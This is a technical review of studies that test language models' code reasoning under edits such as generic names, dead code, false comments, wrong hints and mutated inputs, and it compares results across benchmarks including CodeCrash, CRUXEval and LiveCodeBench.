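### One program and six edits

The small function from the beginning can show all the edits. Here it has its loop written out and a descriptive name:

```python
def sum_large(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n > 2:
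            total += n
    return total

# sum_large([1, 3, 5]) returns 8
```

One edit replaces every name with a generic one:

```python
def f(Var_1):
    Var_2 = 0
    for Var_3 in Var_1:
        if Var_3 > 2:
            Var_2 += Var_3
    return Var_2
```

Another rewrites the conditions in a roundabout way, using one of 16 templates. For example, `if n > 2:` can become:

```python
        if (n > 2) != (n != n):
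```

No ordinary number differs from itself, so `n != n` is false, and the whole condition is true exactly when `n > 2` is.

The dead code consists of unused global variables, branches that never run, and endless functions that nothing calls:

```python
n = 59
def sum_large(nums):
    def funct1():
        while True:
            pass
    while False:
        temp = nums
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
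        if n > 2:
            total += n
    return total
```

The 59 belongs to a separate variable that is also named `n`. Lam and colleagues also made a version of each program that combines generic names, rewritten conditions and dead code.

The remaining edits add false statements in English. The first kind is a set of comments that contradict the code:

```python
def sum_large(nums):
    total = 0           # This variable is only for debugging.
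    for n in nums:
        if n > 2:
            total += n  # This step has no effect.
    return total        # The function always returns zero.
```

Messages of the same kind can also go into print statements, which Python executes:

```python
    print("This loop does not change the result.")
    for n in nums:
```

The last edit is a single plausible but wrong hint about the answer:

```python
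    return total  # The return value is 9
```

Python ignores comments, and a print statement only displays its message on the screen, so every version still returns 8.

Lam and colleagues used Python to parse each program and write it out again, which removed the existing comments and standardised the layout. The result was the baseline. After each edit, they ran the new program on the question's input to confirm that it worked and returned the right value. Running a program doesn't show whether a comment is false, so they checked the added text separately. GPT-4o wrote lists of generic misleading comments, and the researchers hand-picked those that clearly contradicted the code. To make the hints, they gave GPT-4o the correct assertion and had it change only the output, for instance by adding an item to a list, then verified that the new value was wrong.

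### How much accuracy the edits cost

Lam and colleagues found that the edits lowered accuracy in output prediction by an average of 23.2% with direct answering and 13.8% in reasoning mode, relative to the score on the unedited programs. The first version of the paper gives the losses in percentage points as 13.1 for direct answering and 10.1 for reasoning mode (there the relative figures are 23.2% and 13.7%). Average accuracy therefore fell from about 57% to 44% with direct answering, and from about 78% to 67% in reasoning mode. Reasoning mode reduced the loss less in percentage points than in relative terms, because part of the relative improvement comes from the higher starting score.

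These averages give the combined edit half the weight, the hints a quarter, and the comments and print statements an eighth each. The next table shows the loss from each edit in percentage points, averaged over the 17 models. The first three edits have results only for direct answering.

| Edit | CRUXEval, direct | LiveCodeBench, direct | CRUXEval, reasoning | LiveCodeBench, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
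| Generic names | 2.4 | 8.2 | – | – |
| Rewritten conditions | 1.5 | 1.9 | – | – |
| Dead code | 8.0 | 3.9 | – | – |
| All three combined | 13.2 | 15.5 | 8.4 | 14.5 |
| False comments | 12.0 | 16.0 | 9.6 | 13.4 |
| False print statements | 12.3 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 18.3 |
| Wrong hint | 7.1 | 17.8 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

Of the edits, rewriting the conditions most clearly adds work for a model that tracks state, because each condition then takes several operations to evaluate. This edit lowered scores by less than two points. False comments add no computation, but they lowered scores by about 13 points across both benchmarks. If a model only tracked state and sometimes made mistakes, rewritten conditions would lower its scores more than false comments would.

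Print statements with false messages lowered scores by slightly more points in reasoning mode than in direct answering. Lam and colleagues noticed that models usually copied the print statements into their step-by-step account of the run. Copying them was correct, since Python does execute them, but it also put the false messages in the middle of the model's own reasoning.

Larger models in a family were usually more robust, whereas some of the models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested with swapped function names got worse with size. The trend depends partly on whether the loss is measured as a percentage of the original score or in points. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 lost 23% of its score and the 405-billion-parameter version lost 16%, but the larger model lost slightly more points (9.1 against 8.1) because it started with a higher score. The largest versions of Qwen2.5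 and GPT-4o lost less than the smallest on both measures.

### What a descriptive name is worth

Every function in CRUXEval is named `f`, while LiveCodeBench functions have names that describe the task, such as `minimumCost` or `alternatingSubarray`. Generic names lowered scores by 2.4 points on CRUXEval and 8.2 on LiveCodeBench, a difference Lam and colleagues attribute to the descriptive names.

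A name that describes the problem can help a model without the model tracking state. The model can solve the described problem and skip the code. The name may also lead it to recall a memorised example, because LeetCode problems are public and come with worked cases.

The models with the highest scores on LiveCodeBench lost the most points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 74% to 57%, while Llama 3.3 70B fell only from 48% to 47%. Claude's lead over Llama shrank from 25 points to 10, so more than half of that lead seems to have depended on the names. On CRUXEval, the same edit lowered Claude's score by less than two points.

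This comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the two benchmarks differ in more than the names in their code. LiveCodeBench programs are more complex, and labels such as `Var_3` and `Var_6` are easier to mix up than `ans` and `nums`. A model that tracked every variable might therefore make more mistakes after the renaming. A cleaner test would give CRUXEval's functions descriptive names, or rename LiveCodeBench's functions but not their variables.

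Dead code, by contrast, did twice as much harm on CRUXEval as on LiveCodeBench. Lam and colleagues think that LiveCodeBench's descriptive names, which this edit leaves in place, helped the models pick out the lines that matter. Their explanation fits the results of the combined edit, which also removed the names and did more harm on LiveCodeBench. But CRUXEval's functions are also very short, so a few blocks of dead code can easily contain more lines than the code that runs.

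### Correct steps and a wrong answer

In reasoning mode, a model's written steps can show where an error first occurs. Lam and colleagues published transcripts that show two quite different kinds of failure.

In the first kind of error, the model fails to follow the program. One CRUXEval function with all the structural edits has a loop that builds a string letter by letter, and an inserted second loop that never runs. DeepSeek-V3 recognized that the second loop never runs, but treated the line that builds the string as part of it. It therefore concluded that the string stays empty and answered 0 instead of the correct 2.

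In the second kind of error, the model follows the program correctly but then gives a different answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to find the length of the longest alternating stretch in the list `[2, 3, 4, 3, 4]`. Its steps reached the correct length, 4, but it then gave the final value as 3, matching a hint in the program. Qwen2.5 72B correctly counted each letter in a piece of text but answered with an empty list, as a print statement had claimed. GPT-4o made a similar error when given false comments, although its steps never mentioned them.

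In their slides on the final version, Lam and colleagues say a model shows *distractibility* when such text diverts its reasoning, and *rationalization* when it invents reasons for a wrong hint. The published cases are hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how common each failure is. They do show that a model can write out the right execution state and still answer wrongly, so some of the 13.8% loss must come from what models did with the state after working it out.

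The researchers also tried telling three models to ignore the comments. The table gives their accuracy on LiveCodeBench in per cent.

| Model and mode | No comments | False comments | False comments, told to ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 68 | 40 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning | 92 | 70 | 82 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 65 | 46 | 46 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning | 94 | 87 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, direct | 55 | 48 | 48 |
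| Qwen2.5 72B, reasoning | 90 | 85 | 86 |

Telling these models to ignore the comments made almost no difference when they answered directly. Apparently they couldn't ignore them without working through intermediate steps. When DeepSeek-V3 could reason first, it recovered about half of the performance it had lost.

### Reasoning models and runaway checking

The reasoning models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B) were much more robust to most edits. The next table shows their accuracy on LiveCodeBench, the changes in percentage points, and the average number of tokens they generated per question.

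| Model | Unedited | Combined edit | False comments | Wrong hint | Tokens, unedited | Tokens, wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0 | −0.6 | −12.3 | −19.6 | 240 | 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0 | −0.2 | −5.6 | −28.4 | 1,084 | 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8 | −1.3 | −2.7 | −0.6 | 906 | 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −1.0 | 1,518 | 3,713 |

The combined edit lowered the 17 ordinary models' scores by 14.5 points on the same programs in reasoning mode, but it hardly affected these models. The edit removes the names and clutters the code, so their answers on these programs must come mostly from the code itself.

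Lam and colleagues report that wrong hints raised token use by a factor of two to three, although o3-mini at low effort stayed below that range. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B used the extra tokens for checking and nearly always kept the right answer. With these hints, o3-mini did worse at higher effort. At its high setting, it solved every unedited LiveCodeBench question but got more than a quarter of them wrong when they included a wrong hint.

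QwQ-32B's checking occasionally got out of control, which Lam and colleagues call *reasoning collapse*. One case involved the function `minimumSum`, which returns the smallest sum of three numbers, taken in list order, whose middle number is the largest, or −1 if no such triple exists. The numbers in `[6, 5, 4, 3, 4, 5]` only fall and then rise, so the function returns −1, but the false hint gave 12.

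QwQ-32B worked through the loops twice and got −1 both times. When it came to the hint, it rechecked its work repeatedly and always got the same result. It then searched for combinations of numbers that add up to 12, and the list happens to contain 3, 4 and 5. After writing that it was confused, it generated the word "Hmm" more than 12,000 times until it was cut off at over 32,000 tokens. The number of hesitation words such as "wait" and "perhaps" grew roughly with the square of the transcript's length.

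Such extreme cases were rare, occurring in 4 of the 479 LiveCodeBench questions. They are also poor evidence of pattern matching, because the model found the right answer early and kept finding it again, but couldn't dismiss a comment that contradicted it.

### When it makes sense to trust a comment

In ordinary work, a comment is evidence about the code because its author usually knew what the program was supposed to do. A programmer in a hurry can reasonably rely on it. CodeCrash's standard prompts don't warn the model that comments may be false.

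When a model's own answer and a hint disagree, and their errors are independent, the hint is more likely to be right if hints are right more often than the model is. The 17 models were right about 57% of the time when answering directly, so following a hint would be sensible if two-thirds of such hints in real code were true. In reasoning mode, their accuracy on unedited programs rose to 78%, and the average loss from wrong hints fell from 11.1 points to 4.6. One would expect this if models give hints less weight as their own answers become more reliable.

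But o3-mini at high effort doesn't fit this account. Its own answers on LiveCodeBench were always right, so it had nothing to gain from the hints. Trusting the false comments is also hard to excuse, because many of them openly contradict the line next to them. Print statements don't normally document what a function returns, yet false ones did about as much harm as false comments when models answered directly.

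### False information, extra length and lost information

The average loss of 23.2% combines the effects of different changes. Generic names remove information, dead code makes the program longer, and false comments both lengthen it and add false information. CodeCrash has no version with true comments, or with neutral comments of the same length, which would separate the effect of length from the effect of falsehood.

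Other results help to separate the effect of false information from the effect of added length. A wrong hint adds only a few words, so nearly all of the drop in score must come from the false information. Lam and colleagues also added the longer false comments to CRUXEval's *input prediction* questions, where the model must find an input for a given output, and the average score in direct answering rose by 2.2 points. The extra length alone is therefore unlikely to explain a 12-point drop in output prediction on the same benchmark.

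The gain doesn't mean that the models understood the programs better. Several inputs can produce the required output, and the false comments led GPT-4o, for example, to choose one that avoided the complicated branches. This shortcut could also hide a small loss caused by the extra length.

Removing cues and adding false ones also test different things. The unedited programs contained the variable names, so if accuracy falls when the names are removed, they had helped to produce the original answers. The researchers had stripped out the comments, so comments contributed nothing to the models' scores of 57% and 78% on the unedited programs. A model might track state quite well in a program without comments and still be misled by a false comment.

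CodeCrash doesn't test false names, such as `product` for a running total. GPT-4's mistake with the argument called `prefix` in CRUXEval suggests that false names could cause more errors than generic ones. They can also mislead human readers.

### Results on newer models

*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models with CodeCrash's edits. The team, which includes Lam, used problems from the programming sites GeeksforGeeks and HackerRank and masked the function names beforehand. Judging by the scores, the set has about 200 questions, so each question is worth about half a point. The changes in the table are relative to the score on the unedited code.

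| Model and mode | Unedited accuracy | Combined edit | False comments | False prints | Wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning | 99.5% | +0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 100.0% | −1.0% | −0.5% | −0.5% | −1.9% |
| o4-mini, reasoning | 99.0% | −0.5% | −13.6% | −1.5% | −6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning | 94.7% | −8.6% | −2.5% | −7.1% | −7.6% |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 98.6% | −4.4% | −4.9% | −3.4% | −3.4% |
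| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 97.6% | −2.5% | −27.6% | −10.8% | −8.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, direct | 85.6% | −7.9% | −7.9% | −7.3% | −3.9% |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 78.8% | −12.8% | −30.5% | −27.4% | −20.7% |

None of the edits changed the results of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro much. On programs like these, their answers evidently don't depend on variable names, and false text rarely overrides what they work out from the code.

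Gao and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are generally more robust, but that neither reasoning nor size guarantees robustness. Qwen3 235B lost more than a quarter of its score to false comments, over five times as much as the far smaller Qwen3 32B. Both had nearly perfect scores on the unedited programs, so those scores didn't predict the difference. Among the models that answered directly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most robust, with an average loss of 6.7%.

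## Finding bugs, describing code and writing tests after small edits

Output prediction covers one run of a program on one input. Programmers more often ask language models to find a bug, explain what a function does, or write tests it should pass. These tasks require a model to detect edits that change what the code does and ignore edits that change only how it is written.

For example, a model that always gives the textbook description of merge sort, a common sorting method, passes every invariance test but fails a sensitivity test when an edit deletes a line the method needs.

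### Locating the same bug twice

Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability of Large Language Models*, tested both abilities in one experiment. They took 637 Python and 670 Java programs, each with an English description of what it should do, and put a fault into a single line of each. The fault was a loop with the wrong end point, a misplaced `return`, or a swapped logical or arithmetic operator. A model received the faulty program and the description and had to give the faulty line's number. They kept a task only if at least one model solved it, because the description of a task that no model solved might have been too vague.

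Researchers asked ten models, from the small Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to Claude Sonnet 4.5, to find faults in programs. Whenever a model found the fault, they edited the program without changing its behavior and asked the same model again, with no record of its first answer. They added dead code or misleading comments, gave variables misleading names, changed the order of the functions (in Java only), or combined some of these edits. They ran 750,013 tasks in total. After the edits, the models failed to find 78% of the faults they had found before.

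One of the programs solves the N-queens puzzle, which asks for every way to place N queens on an N×N chessboard so that none attacks another. The fault was in the function that checks whether a square is safe:

```python
for i, j in zip(range(row, n-1, 1), range(col, -1, -1)):
```

This loop follows a diagonal down the board, but it stops one row early because it uses `n-1` instead of `n`. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the fault. Haroon and colleagues then renamed `solveNQueens` to `howManyQueens` and `board` to `final_result`, and added a comment saying that the function checks how many queens are on the board. After these changes, Claude identified a harmless line that adds an empty list to the results as the fault.

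Misleading variable names, which CodeCrash didn't test, reduced accuracy the least. Models still found 29% of the faults after that edit, compared with 26% after misleading comments and 20% after dead code. Changing the order of Java functions cut accuracy by 83%, although it added no text.

The position of the fault also mattered. Haroon and colleagues placed faults at random points in all four quarters of the programs, but 56% of the faults that models located were in the first quarter and only 6% were in the last.

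### How much of the loss comes from the edits

The 78% figure is hard to interpret because Haroon and colleagues report no second attempt on the unedited programs. Before the edits, the ten models located only about a quarter of the faults on average, and some of those successes were probably lucky and unlikely to be repeated. In the extreme case where every attempt has a one-in-four chance of success, a model would miss 75% of the faults it had found earlier even if nobody had edited the program. Real success is less random, since some faults are easier to find than others, but without that comparison it is unclear how much of the loss the edits caused.

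The results for repeated edits suggest that luck played a large part. The same kind of edit was applied up to eight times to each program. After one edit, models still found 43% of the Python faults they had originally found, and after eight edits they found 29%. For Java, the figures were 16% and 9%. In Python, the first edit appears to lower the rate by 57 points and the next seven together by only 14, as one would expect if models could easily have missed many of the faults they originally found. The smaller decline from one edit to eight is better evidence that the edits themselves do harm, because luck on the unedited programs can't explain it.

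Another problem is that answers are scored by line number, so a model that picks out the faulty statement but miscounts its line gets no credit. The programs averaged 250 lines, and miscounting is more likely further down a program, which could produce the same position effect. Inserting comments or dead code also shifts the line numbers, whereas renaming variables doesn't, and renaming did the least damage. Haroon and colleagues suggest instead that models attend less to code far from the start. *Order Matters!* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) investigates a similar bias from input order in fault localisation. Neither explanation would show that a model can't follow a program's execution.

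Finding a bug requires comparing the program with its purpose across all inputs, which predicting its output doesn't. But it may require less execution than output prediction. Standard solutions to the N-queens puzzle check the whole diagonal, so a model could spot the odd `n-1` by comparing the code with solutions it remembers. Remembering those solutions would mislead a model that had to predict the faulty program's output.

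### Swapping operators in both directions

An edit that works in both directions can separate the effect of familiarity from random error. Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, had earlier used such an edit to study code completion. They focused on control flow (the order in which statements run) and data flow (how values pass between variables). They took a correct solution to a programming problem, edited it without changing its behavior, and cut off both versions at the same place. A model completed each version, and the researchers ran the completed programs on test cases.

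They swapped the two branches of an `if` statement and negated its condition, exchanged two independent statements, or renamed variables in various ways. Their measure was the average mutation effect:

AME = average of | A(edited) − A(original) |

Here A is 1 if the completed program passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Across ten models, the effect reached 34%. For GPT-4, the effect was between 2% and 7% on simpler problems and between 5% and 22% on contest problems. The formula also counts cases where an edit turns a failure into a success, so a model that succeeds erratically would have a high score even if it didn't rely on familiar code.

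A further analysis of one model, StarCoder, avoids this problem. When Hooda and colleagues replaced `>` with `<=` and swapped the branches to match, correct completions fell by 17%, compared with only 1.5% for the reverse replacement. In the training data they examined, `>` was almost four times as common as `<=`. For the other two pairs of operators, correct completions also fell more when the rarer operator replaced the more common one. Random errors should affect both directions about equally, so this is fairly good evidence that StarCoder relied on familiar forms.

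### Describing what the code does

Khatib, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, tested only sensitivity. They made one edit that changed a program's meaning, then asked a model to explain the original and edited versions "in plain English", each in a new session. People compared the two summaries and counted the edit as detected if they could tell from them what had changed.

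In this example, the last line originally returned `self.heap[0]`:

```python
def get_min(self):
    if not self.heap:
        return None
    return self.heap[-1]
```

A min-heap is a list that keeps its smallest item first. The edited function returns the last item instead of the first, but GPT-4 said both versions return the smallest item.

The first experiment used 12 Python programs that the researchers had created with GPT-4's help, and 324 edits. GPT-4's summaries reflected fewer of the edits as the programs became more complex:

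| Type of program | Edits reflected in the summary |
|---|---|
| Single function | 76.5% |
| Single class | 33.3% |
| Several classes | 28.4% |
| Several classes with parts that run at the same time | 17.3% |

In their second experiment, Khatib and colleagues made three edits to each of 50 human-written programs, most of them single functions. GPT-4's summaries reflected 49.3% of these edits and GPT-5.2's reflected 85.3%. This gain is much larger than the 1% to 2% improvements in bug finding that Haroon and colleagues measured between versions of Claude and Gemini.

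Khatib and colleagues describe two ways summaries failed. Some were too general to mention the changed line. For example, one edit removed a function's return value, but neither summary had specified what the function returned. Other summaries described the original program rather than the edited one. GPT-4 wrote that a merge sort increased an index, although the researchers had deleted that line. It also described a ratio as size divided by capacity when the edited code multiplied the two. A third edited program printed the contents of customers' shopping carts but kept the label "Wallet: ", and GPT-4 wrote that it printed their wallet balances.

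Only the summaries that described the original program are good evidence of pattern matching. A summary that leaves out a detail may still do what the prompt asked, since a plain-English explanation of a long program has to omit most of its lines. The programs with undetected edits had a median length of 116 lines, compared with 60 for those with detected edits. Khatib and colleagues don't report how many failures were of each kind, so the fall from 76.5% to 17.3% may partly reflect less detailed summaries. Asking a direct question, such as which item `get_min` returns, would distinguish an omitted detail from a misreading of the code.

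The position of an edit made no significant difference to GPT-4's summaries. Summarizing didn't require counting lines, so miscounting is a plausible explanation for at least part of the position effect in bug finding, though the summarized programs were also shorter.

A summary has to hold for every input, so it is broader than a prediction about one run. A model can also write a correct summary without tracking execution state, because "returns the last item" is little more than a paraphrase of `heap[-1]`. When GPT-5.2 detected an edit, it called the code wrong in more than 48% of cases, using words such as "bug" or "should be". Khatib and colleagues suggest that it may be recognising departures from standard patterns, which requires at least reading the changed line but not running the program.

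### Writing tests for a changed program

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. To write one, a model has to predict an output, so writing tests is closer to output prediction than finding bugs or summarising code is. But when writing tests, the model picks the inputs and can avoid difficult ones.

Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, studied how eight models wrote tests for 22,374 variants of Python and Java programs. For each model, they kept only the programs for which all the tests it first wrote passed. They then made five kinds of edit that change what a program does and nine kinds that don't. In a new session, they asked the model to write passing tests based on the code it was given. The prompt didn't describe the program's purpose or mention the edit.

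| | Original program | Semantics-preserving edit | Meaning-changing edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that passed | 100% | 78.9% | 66.5% |
| Branches that the tests ran | 76.1% | 69.2% | 60.6% |

One program reads a number n, then n strings, and counts the distinct ones. The researchers changed its loop from `range(n)` to `range(n - 1)`, so it ignores the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and gave 10 as the expected output, but the edited program returns 9.

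This was typical of the tests that failed. After edits that changed what a program did, the models wrote 119,163 tests, and 23,977 failed. Of those, 23,737 (99%) ran the changed part of the code and passed on the original program. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models relied on patterns from training and didn't adapt to the new behaviour.

The score on the original programs is perfect because of selection, as in the bug-finding experiment. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, needed 2,155 Python programs to produce 100 sets of tests that passed completely. If it had written tests for those 100 programs again, some would probably have failed even without an edit. The 12-point gap between the two kinds of edit is therefore a better estimate of how much the change in behaviour lowered the score than the drop from 100% to 66.5%.

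The 99% figure is harder to explain by chance, because a random slip would rarely give exactly the original program's output. But it doesn't show that the models remembered the original programs. A reader who has never seen the string-counting program could guess that it should read all n strings and that `n - 1` is a mistake. A model that answered 10 may even have correctly tracked the state of the program the author seemed to intend.

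Semantics-preserving edits leave a program's behavior unchanged, so a wrong prediction about the edited program is also wrong about the original. About a fifth of the tests failed after these edits, whereas after meaning-changing edits only 240 failing tests did not fit the original program. Haroon and colleagues don't explain this difference, so it is unclear how much of the 21-point drop comes from wrong predictions about the program's output.

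### The code as written and the code as intended

Programmers usually write tests to check what code *should* do, so a good test fails on code with a bug and passes once someone fixes it. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) call such a test *fault-revealing*, and call a test *fault-enforcing* if it passes on the faulty code and fails on the correct code. If the `n - 1` edit counts as a bug, GPT-5.2's failing test was fault-revealing.

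Charoosaei and colleagues put faults into 145 real code changes from three Python projects and had a language model write tests for them. Between 8% and 17% of the tests were fault-enforcing, and 2.4% to 4.8% were fault-revealing. By the same definition, about 20% of the tests that Haroon, Khan and Gulzar collected after meaning-changing edits would count as fault-revealing. Much of this difference may arise because Charoosaei and colleagues let the model run its tests and revise them for up to six rounds until they passed on the faulty code, which favours tests that accept the fault.

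Models can also follow faulty code without such feedback. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code in LLM-Generated Unit Tests*, gave 11 models 318 Java methods with real bugs. The models wrote more tests that asserted the wrong behaviour when given the buggy code than when given the corrected code. One method should treat two pieces of text as equal if they have the same characters, even when Java stores them as different types of object. The buggy version returned false in that case. A model wrote a test that expected false, whereas a model that always gave the familiar answer would have expected true.

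Zhao and colleagues then had the models describe what a method was meant to do and write tests from that description alone. This produced fewer tests that treated the buggy behaviour as correct and more that exposed the bug. The models could therefore often work out the intended behaviour from buggy code, but whether their tests reflected it depended on the prompt.

This may also explain an odd result for GPT-5.2. In Khatib and colleagues' experiment, 85.3% of the edits were reflected in its summaries, often described as errors. But when it wrote tests after meaning-changing edits, only 56.2% passed, compared with 82.9% for GPT-5 Mini. Haroon and colleagues attribute GPT-5.2's low score to memorisation. It may instead have detected many of the edits, treated them as bugs and written tests for what the program seemed meant to do. The two experiments used different programs, so comparing them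 can't show which explanation is right. Adding a statement to the prompt that every line is intentional would help to distinguish them. Output prediction largely avoids this ambiguity, because the task is to give what the program returns, and CRUXEval's standard prompt includes an instruction to answer even if the function is incorrect.

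## New inputs and rewritten programs on CRUXEval

In their February 2026 study, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr tested how well 14 models predict the outputs of CRUXEval's short Python functions, using variations that the benchmark doesn't contain. Eleven are open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters: five versions of Qwen2.5, one of Llama 3.1, three reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, and two Nemotron models. The other three are OpenAI's GPT-5.2, its much cheaper GPT-5 Nano, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

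For 684 of the 800 programs, the researchers kept the code and generated ten new inputs each. They used *type-aware mutation*, which changes a value in a way that suits its type, such as raising a number by one or dropping an item from a list. The function that adds up numbers greater than 2 might get `[1, 3, 6]` or `[1, 5]` instead of `[1, 3, 5]`. They put the new inputs that made a program crash into a separate test. In other tests, they kept the original inputs and changed the code, either by making four kinds of syntax change that preserve the program's behavior or by giving the variables random names.

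### Ten new inputs for each program

The table shows the share of correct answers on inputs that don't cause a crash.

| Model | Original inputs | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.78% | 96.61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.12% | 79.61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.10% | 99.36% |

GPT-5.2 got six of the 684 original inputs wrong, but about one in five of the new ones. The other two models did as well on the new inputs as on the originals, so the new inputs can't be much harder in general, although Spiess and colleagues warn that mutation may have made some of them longer.

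This result rules out the possibility that GPT-5 Nano and Gemini rely only on memorised answers. They must have a method that carries over to other inputs, which could be state tracking or a shortcut that works for many inputs, such as recognising a common idiom and applying it.

The study's abstract reports that perturbed inputs lower GPT-5.2's accuracy by 20% to 24%. According to the tables, new inputs cause only the losses at the low end of that range, while changes to the code cause the larger ones.

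### How the errors cluster

Spiess and colleagues also report *program-level strict robustness* (PSR), which is the share of programs for which a model gets every new input right:

PSR = (programs with all new inputs answered correctly) / (all programs tested)

GPT-5.2 has a PSR of 56.14%, or 384 of the 684 programs. Suppose its errors were independent, so that every new input had the same 79.61% chance of a correct answer, whatever the program. The chance of ten correct answers in a row would then be

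0.7961¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

and GPT-5.2 would have got everything right for about 70 programs. It did so for more than five times as many, which means that its errors cluster in certain programs. Its roughly 1,395 wrong answers all belong to the other 300 programs, so in those it got between four and five of the ten inputs wrong on average.

The same calculation for the other two models also shows clustering, but less of it:

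| Model | PSR if errors were independent | Actual PSR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 71% | 82.75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 56.14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 97.16% |

Clusters appear whenever some programs are harder than others, so they don't show that GPT-5.2 fails to understand certain programs and can only answer them from memory. They could come from a model that matches patterns and fails on most inputs to an unfamiliar program, or from one that tracks state carefully but gets wrong what one Python method does, and so fails on most inputs to any program that uses the method. The clusters only rule out random slips that affect all programs equally.

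PSR is also not directly comparable with ordinary accuracy. The 43-point gap between GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original inputs (99.12%) and its PSR (56.14%) overstates its loss, because the first figure requires one correct answer per program and the second requires ten. PSR can never be higher than accuracy on the same inputs, and adding inputs can lower it but never raise it. GPT-5 Nano's PSR is 14 points below its accuracy on the original inputs, even though its accuracy barely drops on the new ones. For GPT-5.2, the fair comparison is between its accuracy on the original inputs, 99.12%, and its accuracy on the new ones, 79.61%.

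### Rewritten and renamed code

In the tests of changed code, the models had to answer for the original input. The table gives accuracy in per cent for nine of the 14 models.

| Model | Original code | Changed syntax | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 40.0 | 40.5 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 62.6 | 60.3 | 61.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 66.1 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.9 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
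| Nemotron 7B | 47.0 | 37.2 | 44.8 |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6 | 57.9 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 95.8 | 98.4 |

Random names lowered the scores of all 14 models, by 4.3 points on average, or 2.8 points without GPT-5.2. This fits Lam and colleagues' finding in CodeCrash that generic names lowered CRUXEval scores only slightly. Spiess and colleagues describe this part of their work as a partial reproduction of CodeCrash.

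The two Nemotron models and GPT-5 Nano lost between 9 and 11 points when the syntax changed, several times as much as they lost when the variables were renamed. These models evidently depend more on the form of the code than on its variable names, though some of the loss could also come from extra steps in the rewritten code. Even Gemini, which lost nothing on new inputs, lost 3.5 points when the syntax changed. Spiess and colleagues mention two models that improved, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B and the base version of Qwen2.5 14B, but their table shows a third, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, which gained less than half a point.

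Eight newer models showed a similar weakness on the *CoRE* benchmark (2026). Their accuracy varied significantly between equivalent implementations of the same computation.

In their abstract, Spiess and colleagues contrast the stable but lower scores of the DeepSeek-R1 family with the brittleness of GPT-5.2. I would group the models differently, partly because Gemini's score fell less than DeepSeek-R1 8B's under both kinds of edit.

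GPT-5.2 is the outlier among the 14 models. The abstract gives the DeepSeek family's range as 38% to 67%, but the family's smallest model scored 35.5% with random names.

### Decisions during a run

Spiess and colleagues counted the decisions in each program run. A decision is a point where the program can go one way or another, such as an `if` statement, and they counted it again each time a loop returned to it. Across all models, accuracy was 58.5% for runs with at most one decision, between 45% and 48% for runs with 4 to 15, and 33.7% for runs with more than 27.

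Accuracy falls overall as the number of decisions grows, roughly as one would expect from a model that tracks state and occasionally makes mistakes. But if every decision carried the same risk of error, accuracy would keep falling between 4 and 15 decisions, and instead it stays level. Pattern matching could also produce the overall decline, since the result of a long run is harder to guess. Runs with many decisions mostly come from different programs than runs with few, and those programs may be harder for other reasons.

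The overall correlation was weak, at −0.129. Nemotron 14B had the strongest negative correlation, at −0.314. Gemini was the only model with a positive one, at 0.273, so its correct answers tended to come from runs with more decisions. Spiess and colleagues suggest that decisions may hinder Gemini less and leave the question to later work. Gemini made few mistakes on ordinary inputs, all of them in about 19 programs, so a handful of unusual programs could have produced this result.

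### Inputs that make a program crash

When a Python program can't continue, it raises an *exception*, such as the `TypeError` that the small function raises for `[1, "3", 5]`. Spiess and colleagues collected 834 such cases. A few were endless loops, which they treated as a separate type of exception if the program ran for more than five seconds. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the right type of exception, its message, or a telltale word such as "infinite".

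GPT-5.2 got 14.77% of these cases right with CRUXEval's original prompt, which requires a literal value and doesn't cover exceptions. Spiess and colleagues therefore added an instruction to give the type and message of any exception the code raises. They also changed one of the two solved examples to a function that looks up position 4 in a three-item list, with an `IndexError` as its answer. In another version of the prompt, they told the model to analyse the types of all variables strictly, and in a third they combined the two additions.

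| Prompt | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.95% | 14.77% | 48.56% |
| With types | 73.50% | 15.59% | 81.89% |
| With exceptions | 88.49% | 80.58% | 98.20% |
| With both | 89.93% | 81.30% | 98.92% |

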